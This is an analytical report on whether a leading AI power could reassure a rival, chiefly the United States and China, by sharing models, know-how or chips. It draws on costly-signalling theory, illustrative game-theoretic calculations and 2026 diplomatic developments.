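# Sharing AI capability with a rival power as a signal of restraint

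## What does it mean to reassure a rival by giving it capability?

A state that leads in artificial intelligence may frighten other states, whatever it intends to do with the lead. It could try to reassure a rival by sharing some of its capability, for instance by giving the rival's government a trained model or teaching its engineers how to build one. Sharing would narrow the gap between the two states, so the rival would have less to fear. The rival might also take it as evidence that the leader does not seek domination, because a government that did should be reluctant to give up the means. This second effect is much harder to secure because it depends on what the rival believes.

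The leader here is the state that is ahead in AI, and the recipient is the rival that would receive the capability. A transfer is a voluntary handover by the leader's government, or with its approval, so theft and leaks do not count. A restrained leader would not use superiority in AI to dominate its rivals, whereas a hegemony-seeking leader would if it could. It is hard for the recipient to tell which kind it faces, because the two look much the same from outside. Most discussion assumes that the United States is the leader and China the recipient, though the reasoning would hold for any such pair.

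### The security dilemma

Two neighbouring states that want only to be safe can still drive each other into an arms race. Neither plans to attack, but neither can observe the other's motives, and tanks that can repel an invasion can usually carry one out too. When the first state buys tanks for its defence, the second sees tanks near its border and buys some as well. The first now has evidence that it was right to worry, so it buys more. Both end up poorer and neither is safer, even though each responded sensibly to what it could observe. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950.

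Advanced AI makes the problem harder because a lead in AI might be worth much more than a lead in tanks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) starts from the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority so great that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Powerful AI might provide this advantage through new weapons, devastating cyber-attacks or foreign influence campaigns, and some writers think it could undermine nuclear deterrence. Patell and Guest are not convinced that such an advantage is possible, because its holder would need a series of technical successes to reduce the expected damage from a retaliatory strike to a level it could bear.

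But a rival government need not wait for the technical question to be settled. If it believes that another state will soon be able to dominate it permanently, it has a reason to take preventive action, by sabotage or open attack, while it still can. Patell and Guest point out that a government might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to its existence. Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive action is, and fear could also do damage without leading to war, for example by pushing rivals to develop AI recklessly in order to keep pace.

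Reassurance is harder because private companies build the most capable American systems, and foreign governments may still associate those systems with the state. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts read AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that Google DeepMind built, as a sign of American state power. The leading country's government may therefore have to offer reassurance about capabilities it does not own, and it could not transfer them without the companies' cooperation or some way of compelling it.

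A signal of restraint can be useful without being conclusive. As Patell and Guest observe, a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to get one, and that the leader would use it to crush anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival thinks each of these three things has a one in two chance of being true, given the ones before it. It then puts its chance of ruin at one in eight. If a signal halves the probability that the leader would use its advantage to crush anyone, the chance of ruin falls to one in sixteen, which may be low enough to make an attack seem unwise. Unlike other signals, sharing capability could also lower the probability that the leader is on course for a decisive advantage, because a leader that shares what it has is less likely to end up far ahead.

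Reassuring a rival can also serve the leader's own interests, because a preventive war against a comparable power would be ruinous for the leader even if the leader won. Patell and Guest compare the choice to reassure a rival to moments in the Cold War when the United States, in shaping its nuclear forces, put stability ahead of the capacity to win a nuclear war.

### Type, cheap talk and costly signals

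Signalling theorists call a state's hidden preferences its type, which a rival has to infer from the state's conduct. The preference that matters here is what the leading state would do with overwhelming superiority. The two relevant types are a restrained leader and one that seeks hegemony.

A leader can't show that it is restrained just by saying it has no wish to dominate anyone, because a leader seeking hegemony would say the same thing. It gives up nothing by saying so, and the statement might keep rivals quiet until it is too late for them to act. Such statements are cheap talk. Patell and Guest count private diplomatic assurances as the standard example, though they don't think these are worthless. Years of regular contact can shift beliefs a little, and diplomats need a working channel before they can negotiate anything more substantial.

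A costly signal is an act that informs others about a state's intentions because a state with different intentions would be less willing to make the sacrifice it requires. Similarly, a ten-year guarantee on a refrigerator is evidence of quality because a maker of bad refrigerators would lose money on it. If good and bad makers could offer the guarantee at the same expense and for the same reward, the buyer would learn nothing from it, however large the expense. Theorists say that types, such as good and bad makers, "separate" when they act differently and so reveal themselves, and "pool" when they act alike.

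The usual classification of costs comes from two political scientists. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished sinking costs from tying hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noted that these differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender later does. Varying both gives four combinations, of which Fearon had described only two.

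| | Owed whatever the sender does | Depends on what the sender does |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Paid later** | Installment costs | Tied hands |

Mobilising troops is the textbook example of a sunk cost, because the state cannot recover the money whether or not it fights. A government ties its hands when it makes a public promise that voters or allies would punish it for breaking; it faces no penalty if it keeps its word. Quek's example of an installment cost is a nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, but the host country also knows that the builder will go on paying for guards, maintenance and specialist staff for years. Bomb shelters illustrate reducible costs. They are expensive to dig, and only war offsets part of that expense, because the shelters reduce the state's losses. Digging them therefore makes a government's threat to fight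 somewhat more believable.

These examples all involve threats and show resolve, but a leader that wants to calm a rival needs to show restraint. Patell and Guest adapt the scheme to reassurance. In their version, tied hands means a public pledge not to use AI against other states' sovereignty, which the leader would lose reputation for breaking. A reducible cost could be assets in escrow, which the leader would recover if it kept its promise of restraint and forfeit if it did not.

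They doubt that the two kinds of cost the sender owes regardless of what it does later can reassure a rival. A hegemony-seeking leader gains at least as much as a restrained one from being left in peace until its AI is ready, so it will accept the same costs. They also have doubts about the other two kinds. A penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to a state that has since acquired overwhelming power, which they call the power shift problem. There is also a type shift problem. The theory usually assumes that a state's type stays fixed, but governments change, and so do the people in them, perhaps most of all when domination comes within reach. Even if the recipient believes the signal completely, the administration that sent it may be gone in three years.

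A transfer of capability doesn't fit in any one cell of the table. It is partly a sunk cost, because the leader gives up some of its lead and later good behaviour won't restore it. By Fearon's definition, a pure sunk cost doesn't change how attractive the sender's later options are. A transfer may change this, because a rival that has been given a strong model may be harder to dominate. In that respect it resembles what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an act after which domination becomes very difficult or impossible. Quek remarks that real signals are usually mixtures of this kind. Mobilising troops, for example, is a sunk cost that also improves a state's chances of winning. Whether a restrained leader and a hegemony-seeking one would act differently depends on how much each would lose by the transfer.

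### Costly signals in AI policy

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner brought this body of theory into AI policy in 2023 with *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They worried that governments and companies, competing to deploy AI systems quickly, might misread one another and miscalculate. They adopted all four mechanisms and looked for examples of each in AI.

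Their examples of tied hands include policy statements by a single government, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test models. Sunk costs include licensing and registration rules for AI algorithms and large investments in testing facilities. Installment costs include continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres. For reducible costs, they suggest investment in models that are easier to interpret, since the investor may earn back some of the expense over time.

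The report then covers three cases: military AI and autonomous weapons, the American government's promotion of "democratic AI", and private companies' release of large language models. Its examples for the third case are OpenAI's publication of a document on the risks of GPT-4 alongside the model, and Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot Claude. The delay is the closest of these examples to a signal of restraint, because a company that holds back a product gives competitors time to catch up.

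The signals on the CSET list are promises, tests, rules and disclosure, and none of them involves giving capability to a rival. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes the choice as whether to conceal or reveal a capability, how to reveal it and through which channels. A government can reveal that it has a powerful model, and even let outsiders inspect it, without letting anyone else use it. Disclosure reduces uncertainty about what the leader has but leaves the rival as far behind as before.

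Two of the report's cautions also apply to transfers. First, companies may understand the costs of a signal differently from governments, which matters when companies own the models. Second, signals can have unintended costs. According to the report, American talk of democratic AI could strain relations with partners who do not share democratic values and invite charges of hypocrisy. Giving AI to a rival would presumably alarm some allies too.

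### What a leader could hand over, and whether it could take it back

"Capability" covers several quite different things, and they differ most in what happens if the leader changes its mind.

The most complete single gift is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run, copy and modify the model, and the leader cannot take it back. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that users can change open-weight models, which anyone may download, without the developer's knowledge or control. Patell and Guest note that someone with access to the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The gift is limited in time, because a model that was impressive when the leader handed it over may be mediocre a year later, and the leader can decline to send the next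 one.

Know-how, meaning the methods, data recipes and experience that go into training a model, becomes outdated more slowly. A recipient that absorbs it can build its own successor models, and the leader can stop teaching but cannot take back what the recipient's engineers have learned. Know-how is also awkward to transfer. Some of it can be written down, but some comes only from having trained large models and seen what goes wrong, so a serious transfer would probably require people with that experience to spend time with the recipient's staff. Even then, know-how is of limited use to a state without enough computing power to apply it.

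Chips supply that power. Once they are in another country's data centres, the leader can hardly take them back. It can stop selling more, and it can withhold repairs and software updates, so that the recipient's stock slowly wears out and falls behind. A future leader might have finer control through hardware-enabled guarantees, which are proposed mechanisms built in or around a chip to restrict what its owner can do with it. Patell and Guest report that the technology may still need several years of development.

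With hosted access, the model stays on the leader's computers. The recipient sends in questions or tasks and gets results back, and the leader can end the arrangement at any time. Foreign users lost access this way in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government sent the company an export control order restricting foreign access to that model and its more capable sibling, Mythos. Anthropic then withdrew Fable from public use. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the government had lifted the controls on Fable by mid-July but still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the episode as part of a wider pattern of unpredictable policy. Those foreign users had no quarrel with the United States, so a rival government would have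 to expect worse treatment. If cut off, it would keep the outputs it had already received and could try to train its own model on them, a technique known as distillation, but it would lose access to the original model.

A leader seeking hegemony could give a rival hosted access for years, gain goodwill, and cut off the access a week before trying to dominate. It would be more reluctant to share weights or know-how, because the rival would still have them at that point. Sharing them might therefore persuade a suspicious rival of the leader's restraint, but the leader couldn't take them back if it had misjudged the rival. A cautious leader would prefer to offer hosted access, which reveals less about its intentions.

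### The United States and China in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

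Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Negotiators then held what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 24 September 2026). During Xi's state visit that week, the governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for warning each other of incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House did not say what would count as an incident, and quoted the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In mid-November, EconoTimes still found no public statement of who would staff the channel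 or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

The closest these plans come to a transfer is an exchange of testing methods. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to swap best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This know-how concerns how to check a model for dangers and would do little to help either country build a stronger one.

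Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In signalling theory, most of this is cheap talk, or at best a weak form of tied hands. The two sides remained at odds over the things a leader might actually transfer. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among their unresolved disputes.

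As far as is publicly known, neither government has offered the other its frontier models. The only request on record came from a Chinese think tank, which asked Anthropic for access to Mythos after the company announced in April 2026 that the model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. MacCarthy and Schonander concede that Chinese institutions might find such access useful for defending their own computers. They would still keep the subject out of the official talks because they consider it "politically radioactive" in Washington, a phrase they borrow from the analyst Paul Triolo.

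## When would a transfer tell a restrained leader from one that seeks domination?

Suppose Washington offered Beijing a frontier model. The offer would be evidence of restraint only if a government seeking domination would not have made it.

### Kydd's condition

Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will. A state is trustworthy in this sense if it would rather go on cooperating with a willing partner than take advantage of it, and untrustworthy if it has the opposite preference.

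Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Two players play two rounds, and in each round they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both defect, each gets nothing. A player who cooperates with a defector loses 1. The types differ only in their payoffs against a partner who cooperates. A benign player gets 2 from cooperating in return and 1 from defecting, while a hostile player gets 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. Neither player knows the other's type, and the stakes can be smaller in the first round than in the second.

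An example with these payoffs shows why the condition works. Suppose each player gives the other a one in five chance of being benign, and expects benign players to cooperate in the first round and hostile ones to defect. A player who wins the other's trust in the first round can expect 0.4 from the second, because it collects 2 if its partner is benign, whether it cooperates, as a benign player would, or cheats, as a hostile one would. If the first round has the same stakes as the second, a hostile player always loses 1 by cooperating in it, since it gets 1 instead of 2 from a cooperator and −1 instead of 0 from a defector. A benign player also loses 1 against a defector, but it gains 1 against a cooperator, so its average loss is only 0.6. If the first round is worth half as much as the second, the hostile player's loss falls to 0.5 and the benign player's to 0.3. The expected 0.4 from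 the second round then outweighs only the benign player's loss, so the benign player cooperates in the first round and the hostile player doesn't.

The types separate in this way as long as the first round is worth between 0.4 and about 0.67 of the second. Below that range, hostile players cooperate too, because they risk little by doing so and win trust they can abuse later. Above it, benign players are too afraid to cooperate. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, call this the Goldilocks problem and doubt that real situations often fall inside the range. Kydd replies that the range never vanishes, however little the players trust each other. But it does narrow as trust falls. If each player thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the other is benign, the first round must be worth between 0.2 and 0.25 of the second. Yoder and Haynes found the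 same pattern among volunteers in a laboratory, though it was much weaker than the theory implies.

### Patell and Guest's game

Kydd's hostile player gives up an immediate gain when it cooperates. A state that expects overwhelming superiority in a few years gives up very little by behaving well until then. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this problem applies to rising powers in general. A rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while others can still stop it, so its cooperation is poor evidence of what it will do later. In Yoder's example, American observers in the early 2000s saw little sign that China wanted to overturn the international order, but some noted that an ambitious China would have behaved the same way while its economy grew. With AI, the roles might be reversed, and Beijing would have to judge American intentions.

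Patell and Guest model this problem as a game. Chance first determines whether the leader is restrained or hegemony-seeking, and only the leader learns which. The leader then chooses how large a signal to send. The rival sees the signal and either starts a preventive conflict, which ends the game with a payoff of −c for each side, or waits. If the rival waits, the leader acquires a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth V to a hegemony-seeking leader and nothing to a restrained one, and it hurts the rival more than the conflict would have. If the leader doesn't exploit it, both sides carry on as before and receive a payoff of zero.

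A leader could also signal with a sunk cost, by burning a sum of money m. The rival could then tell the two types apart only if a restrained leader would pay m and one that seeks domination would not.

Suppose a leader can get its rival to stand down by destroying resources worth m, and that the rival will otherwise attack, leaving either type of leader with −c. A restrained leader that destroys the resources ends up with −m, so it will destroy anything up to c. A hegemony-seeking leader that does so will go on to exploit its advantage, gaining dominance worth V. It ends up with V − m, so it will destroy anything up to V + c. If c is 20 and V is 100, the restrained leader stops at 20 and the hegemony-seeking leader at 120. Any loss large enough to deter the hegemony-seeking leader would therefore also deter the restrained one.

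Patell and Guest also tried a version in which a hegemony-seeking leader fears that the rival might catch up if it leaves its advantage unused. Burning money still doesn't distinguish this leader from a restrained one. Spreading the payments over later years doesn't help either, because the leader owes them no matter what it does.

A pledge with a penalty attached works better. The leader owes m only if it exploits its advantage. A restrained leader readily makes the pledge because it never expects to incur the penalty, and a hegemony-seeking leader makes it because a pledge is better than a war. The rival therefore can't tell from the pledge which type it faces. But if m is at least as large as V, the rival doesn't need to know, because even a hegemony-seeking leader wouldn't find domination worth the penalty.

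The power-shift problem is that the penalty is hard to make that large and to keep that large. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments normally punish a state that breaks a promise by refusing to deal with it again, but that threat is weak against a state that has grown powerful enough not to need them.

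The type-shift problem would remain even if the rival knew that the leader is restrained today, because the leader could change before its advantage arrives. Suppose the rival thinks there is a probability p that the leader will be seeking domination by then. If the rival would lose V_B from being dominated and c from attacking now, its expected loss from waiting is p × V_B, so it will wait only if p is no greater than c/V_B. With a loss of 20 from conflict and 100 from domination, the rival can tolerate a one in five chance that the leader changes for the worse. If a change of government is likely before the advantage arrives, a rival might easily put the risk higher than that.

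### Paying in chances of dominance

Burning money makes a hegemony-seeking leader poorer but no further from domination, whereas giving capability to the rival does move it further away. A restrained leader also loses some of its chance of dominance when it shares, but it has no use for that chance. It therefore gives up less of what it values than the hegemony-seeking leader does, which is the difference Kydd's condition requires.

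Patell and Guest do not analyse this case. They define restraint as declining to exploit an overwhelming advantage, and treat preserving a balance in AI capabilities as a separate strategy. They grant that the distinction is partly a matter of definition. The example below is this report's own extension of their game, and its numbers are illustrative.

A transfer of size s, where s is between 0 and 1, cuts the leader's chance of dominance from 1 to 1 − s. It also lowers either type of leader's payoff by ks, which covers lost revenue, lost secrets and any harm the recipient might do with its new capability. If the leader makes no transfer, the rival takes preventive action, which lowers the leader's payoff by c and cuts its chance of dominance to 1 − q. Preventive action is less final here than in the original game, since it might be sabotage that only partly works.

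Suppose the rival leaves the leader alone if it shares. A restrained leader then gets −ks from sharing and −c from refusing, so it shares if ks is less than c. A hegemony-seeking leader gets (1 − s)V − ks from sharing and (1 − q)V − c from refusing, so it refuses if (s − q)V is greater than c − ks. Sharing distinguishes the two types when both conditions hold. With V = 100, c = 20, k = 10 and q = 0.3, the payoffs are as follows.

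| Size of transfer | Hegemony-seeking leader | Restrained leader |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the rival acts | 50 | −20 |
| s = 0.1 | 89 | −1 |
| s = 0.5 | 45 | −5 |
| s = 0.9 | 1 | −9 |

To avoid sabotage, a hegemony-seeking leader would give up a tenth of its chance, because a payoff of 89 is much better than 50. A restrained leader would make the same gift, so the rival learns nothing from it and has no reason to stand down. At s = 0.5, the hegemony-seeking leader would rather accept sabotage, since 45 is worse than 50, while the restrained leader still prefers −5 to −20. Their choices begin to differ at about s = 0.45.

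Whatever the numbers, if a restrained leader is willing to share, then c − ks is positive, and the second condition can hold only if s is greater than q. A transfer that separates the types must therefore set the leader back further than the preventive action would have. This rules out most of what a government might feel comfortable offering, such as last year's model.

However, a transfer reverses the power-shift problem. A bigger prize makes a hegemony-seeking leader willing to burn more money to signal restraint, but it makes a transfer a greater sacrifice, because the transfer lowers the leader's chances of winning that prize. If dominance is worth 1,000 and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls from 0.45 to 0.32. If dominance is worth only 50, perhaps because the leader has an even chance of getting it, the threshold rises to 0.58. A transfer is therefore best at exposing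 the governments that a rival has most reason to fear.

A leader with good intentions must also be able to share without too much harm to itself, and Yoder thinks many attempts at reassurance fail on this condition. Most of the signals that scholars recommend, such as cutting forces or passing up an easy expansion, reduce a state's power to exploit others but also leave it more exposed, both to the state it wants to reassure and to third parties. In the example, k stands for this exposure. If k is 50 instead of 10, a restrained leader will share only up to s = 0.4, and a hegemony-seeking leader refuses only above s = 0.33. If k is 70, no transfer separates the types. The range of transfers that separate them closes once kq reaches c. At that point, a transfer that matches the preventive action's damage to the leader's prospects also matches the action's other harms to the leader. A leader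 with several rivals, or with good reason to fear what the recipient would do with the model, may be in this position.

Yoder adds that arms control agreements and economic ties are credible signals only if they favour the other side. A hostile state would also sign an agreement that improved its own relative position. By the same reasoning, an exchange that improved both countries' AI equally might benefit both, but it would leave the leader as far ahead as before, so s in the example would be close to zero.

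### Removing capability

A transfer can change what the rival believes, but it also changes what the leader can do. This second effect can protect the rival even if its beliefs stay the same.

Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that missing information is only one cause of war. Large, rapid shifts in power can also lead to war, because a state that is about to become much stronger cannot commit itself to moderation afterwards, even if its rivals know its present intentions perfectly.

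Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why the rising state doesn't solve this problem by giving up some of its future power in advance. In Chadefaux's model, the two states know everything about each other, so neither has anything to signal. They bargain over a territory and over the resources that determine who would win a war. When they can bargain over both, they never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. By conceding capability now, the rising state reduces what it can demand later.

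Chadefaux offers historical cases. In the eighteenth century, the French foreign minister Choiseul held the rebuilt French navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped much of what was to be the most powerful battle fleet in the world. Both concessions directly affected the military balance, and Britain could check Choiseul's by counting French ships, even if it distrusted him.

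A transfer of AI can work in the same way if it is large enough. If we again assume, as Patell and Guest do, that preventive conflict would remove the danger completely, a rival that has received nothing waits only if p, the chance that the leader seeks hegemony, is at most c/V_B. A transfer of size s lowers the chance of domination from p to p(1 − s), so the rival now waits if p(1 − s) is at most c/V_B. Suppose the rival would lose 20 from conflict (c) and 100 from domination (V_B). Without a transfer, it waits if p is at most 0.2. A transfer of 0.5 raises that limit to 0.4. After a transfer of 0.8 or more, the rival has no reason to attack even if it is certain that the leader seeks hegemony.

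A transfer of s = 0.5 therefore depends heavily on what the recipient infers from it. If the inference is wrong, or if the next election brings in a different sort of government, the recipient still faces an even chance of domination. A near-complete transfer requires much less trust. A new president cannot take back a model that the recipient already runs on its own computers. Removing the capability to dominate is therefore the only answer to the type-shift problem that doesn't depend on predicting American politics.

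Chadefaux anticipated that knowledge, experience and military skill would be very hard to hand over. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because they win wars only in combination with material resources, and a state can always give up more of those. In AI, the obvious material resource is computing power. A leader might share everything its engineers know and remain far ahead because it has many more chips, so the true value of s would be small.

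Some capabilities also can't be divided. Chadefaux gives the example of a state's first nuclear weapon, since a state can't concede half of it. The state may then have to choose between a concession too small to satisfy its rival and one so large that it comes to fear the rival instead. A model's weights are indivisible in a similar way. If the recipient had more chips than the leader, the weights might be all it needed to move ahead.

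The most serious difficulty is that the leader can rebuild the advantage it gives up. A state that scraps its battleships keeps its shipyards, and Chadefaux accepts that the benefits of such a gesture may be temporary if the state's economy keeps growing faster than its rival's. An AI developer that shares a model keeps both its laboratories and the model. The leader could share each new model too, but whoever was in government at the time would have to decide to do so, and the type-shift problem would return. Sharing know-how would have a longer-lasting effect, but the leader would give up more.

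Special hardware might eventually offer a compromise. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a leader could let its models run on secure chips in another state's possession. The other state could use the model privately, and the leader could not withdraw it. The recipient could not change the model, pass it on or remove its safeguards. In the terms of the example, this would reduce k much more than s. The arrangement would survive a change of government in the leading country, but the recipient would still depend on the leader for the next model.

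### Hidden reserves

The rival sees the model it receives but not s, which depends on everything the leader still has. This weakens the example, because a leader seeking hegemony would try to make a transfer look larger than it was.

A transfer close to the threshold is easy to fake. Suppose the leader appears to hand over s = 0.5, which lowers its payoff by 5, but keeps something important back. Its chance of dominance is then higher than the 50 per cent the rival assumes. If what it kept raises that chance to 55 per cent, the leader's payoff returns to 50, the same as if it had refused to share. If the chance is any higher, the leader does better by pretending to be restrained than by refusing.

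A bigger transfer leaves more room for error. After an apparent transfer of 0.9, at a loss of 9 to the leader, the reserve would have to raise the leader's chance from 10 per cent to 59 per cent before the pretence was worthwhile. A leader that wants the recipient to believe it therefore has reason to share more, although it also has more to lose if it has misjudged the recipient. The leader must also share something the recipient would not otherwise have had, since it gives up little by sharing a capability that is about to leak.

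The reserve could be a better model than the one the leader shared, a large stock of chips, or technologies developed with AI. Patell and Guest observe that powerful models would speed up research in general, and that the resulting technologies could threaten other states without further help from the models. A rival that received every model the leader had might still worry about the weapons the leader had already designed with them.

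Outside checks could shrink the reserve but would be unlikely to eliminate it. To show that it had no undisclosed systems, the United States might have to let others track large amounts of computing power on its territory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains that partial coverage isn't enough, because secure chips in one data centre provide evidence only about the work done there, not in other data centres or secret facilities. A government could even let some of its chips "go missing" and deny all knowledge of them, which would be plausible if enough chips really did go missing.

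### More than two kinds of leader

Some governments would very much like to dominate their rivals, others would do it if it were easy, and a single government may contain both views. The example can reflect this range, rather than just two types, by letting V, the value a leader places on dominance, vary. With the other numbers unchanged, a transfer of s = 0.5 deters only leaders who value dominance at more than 75. Leaders who value it less would make the transfer to avoid the sabotage. The recipient could therefore conclude that the leader did not value dominance very highly, but not that it placed no value on it. If the leader gave up its entire chance of dominance, the threshold would fall from 75 to about 14, and leaders who still made the transfer would have lost the means to act on their ambitions anyway.

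Refusals are harder to interpret. In the example, every restrained leader shares, so a rival can treat a refusal as proof of bad intentions. But a restrained president might refuse because Congress objected or because the companies that own the models would not cooperate. Suppose the rival thinks the leader is equally likely to be of either type, that no hegemony-seeking leader would share, and that four out of five restrained leaders would also refuse. After a refusal, it should raise its estimate that the leader seeks hegemony from 50 per cent to only about 56. So a transfer can be strong evidence of restraint even though a refusal is only weak evidence that the leader seeks hegemony. This helps the many governments that will never make a transfer, but it also weakens a leader's motive to share, since a rival that draws no conclusion from a refusal has no new reason to punish it.

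### A rival able to act

In Yoder's account, a state has no reason to reassure a rival that cannot harm it. If preventive action by the rival would achieve nothing and do the leader no harm, even a restrained leader does better by keeping its model, unless it has some other reason to be generous.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would take preventive action. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's AI programme, and attacking its data centres would mean striking a nuclear power over activity that looked harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis rather than let the Soviet Union gain an advantage. Rendall and colleagues think preventive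 action would be most likely if it became clear that one side's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

The rival must also expect the action to do it more good than harm. If sabotage would cut the chance of domination by 30 percentage points, a rival certain that the leader sought hegemony would gain from it only if domination were more than about three times as bad as the consequences of the sabotage. The consequences of an open attack between nuclear powers could include most of the harm the rival feared from domination.

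Milder responses are more plausible. Yoder notes that American uncertainty about China's intentions led to competition and hedging, but not preventive war. A rival that feared the leader's AI might similarly race harder, restrict trade or steal what it could. Suppose such a response lowers the leader's payoff by only 5 and its chance of dominance by 0.1. Transfers between about 0.14 and 0.5 then separate the two types, so a restrained leader can show its restraint with a much smaller transfer than before.

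A very strong rival instead increases the transfer needed to tell the two types apart. If preventive action would cut the leader's chance of dominance by 0.6, at the original cost of 20, only a transfer above 0.73 separates them. If it would cut that chance by more than 0.9, no transfer does, because even a hegemony-seeking leader would give everything away to avoid the attack. A recipient that is very confident in its own saboteurs should therefore assume that a leader making a generous offer had no better choice. The recipient would be safe once it had the capability, but it would know no more about the leader's intentions than before.

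## Does sharing reassure if the capability will soon leak anyway?

In the worked example, a hegemony-seeking leader refuses to make a large transfer because the transfer would greatly reduce its chance of dominance. But refusing protects that chance only if the rival can't get the capability some other way. The rival might steal the model, train its own on the model's outputs or make the same discoveries itself. A leader that expects to lose its lead soon gives up little by sharing now, and may earn some goodwill. If a hegemony-seeking leader would share for that reason, the rival can't treat sharing as evidence of restraint.

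### How much leakage a signal can survive

Let L be the fraction of a transfer's effect that the rival would get anyway, by any route. A leader that shares still has a 1 − s chance of dominance. Without leakage, a leader that refuses has a 1 − q chance, because sabotage reduces it by q. Leakage lowers this to (1 − q)(1 − Ls).

With the earlier numbers (V = 100, c = 20, k = 10 and q = 0.3), a hegemony-seeking leader gets 45 from transferring s = 0.5. Refusing gives it 50 − 35L, so it refuses only if L is below about 0.14. A transfer of half the leader's chance therefore stops being informative once about a seventh of it would have leaked anyway. Larger transfers stay informative at higher values of L. At s = 0.8, the hegemony-seeking leader gets 12 from sharing and 50 − 56L from refusing, so the types separate if L is below about 0.68. Even a complete transfer stops being informative once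 L passes 0.86.

If all of the capability will leak, no transfer can distinguish a restrained leader from a hegemony-seeking one, whatever the parameter values. The rival gets the capability whether or not the leader shares it, so either type of leader loses only ks by sharing and avoids sabotage. A restrained leader shares if ks is less than c, but a hegemony-seeking leader then does better by sharing too.

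The signal withstands more leakage if dominance is worth more to the leader, and even more if the rival's response is milder. If dominance is worth 1,000 instead of 100, a transfer of 0.5 still separates the types with leakage (L) of up to 0.53. With the mild response considered earlier, which lowers the leader's payoff by 5 and its chance of dominance by 0.1, a transfer of 0.4 separates the types unless L exceeds about 0.8, because a hegemony-seeking leader has little to fear from refusing to share.

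Leakage can also calm a rival without giving it any information about the leader. In the earlier example, a rival that received nothing would wait only if it put the chance that the leader sought hegemony at 0.2 or less. If it expected to get half of a 0.8 transfer through leaks anyway, that limit would rise to 0.33.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually estimate how soon a capability will spread by taking a follower's new model, finding when a leading model first did as well, and counting the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, 29 days later, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Several earlier flagship models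 were roughly two to six months behind at launch.

The answer also depends on what counts as catching up. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged leading ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, but it counted an open-weight model as level unless the leading one was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Scores differed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that the frontier advances 14 points a year, which would make the gap about seven months.

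Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests, which makes the lag look shorter. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) therefore keeps some of its tests private. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's private software test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI had earlier put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind.

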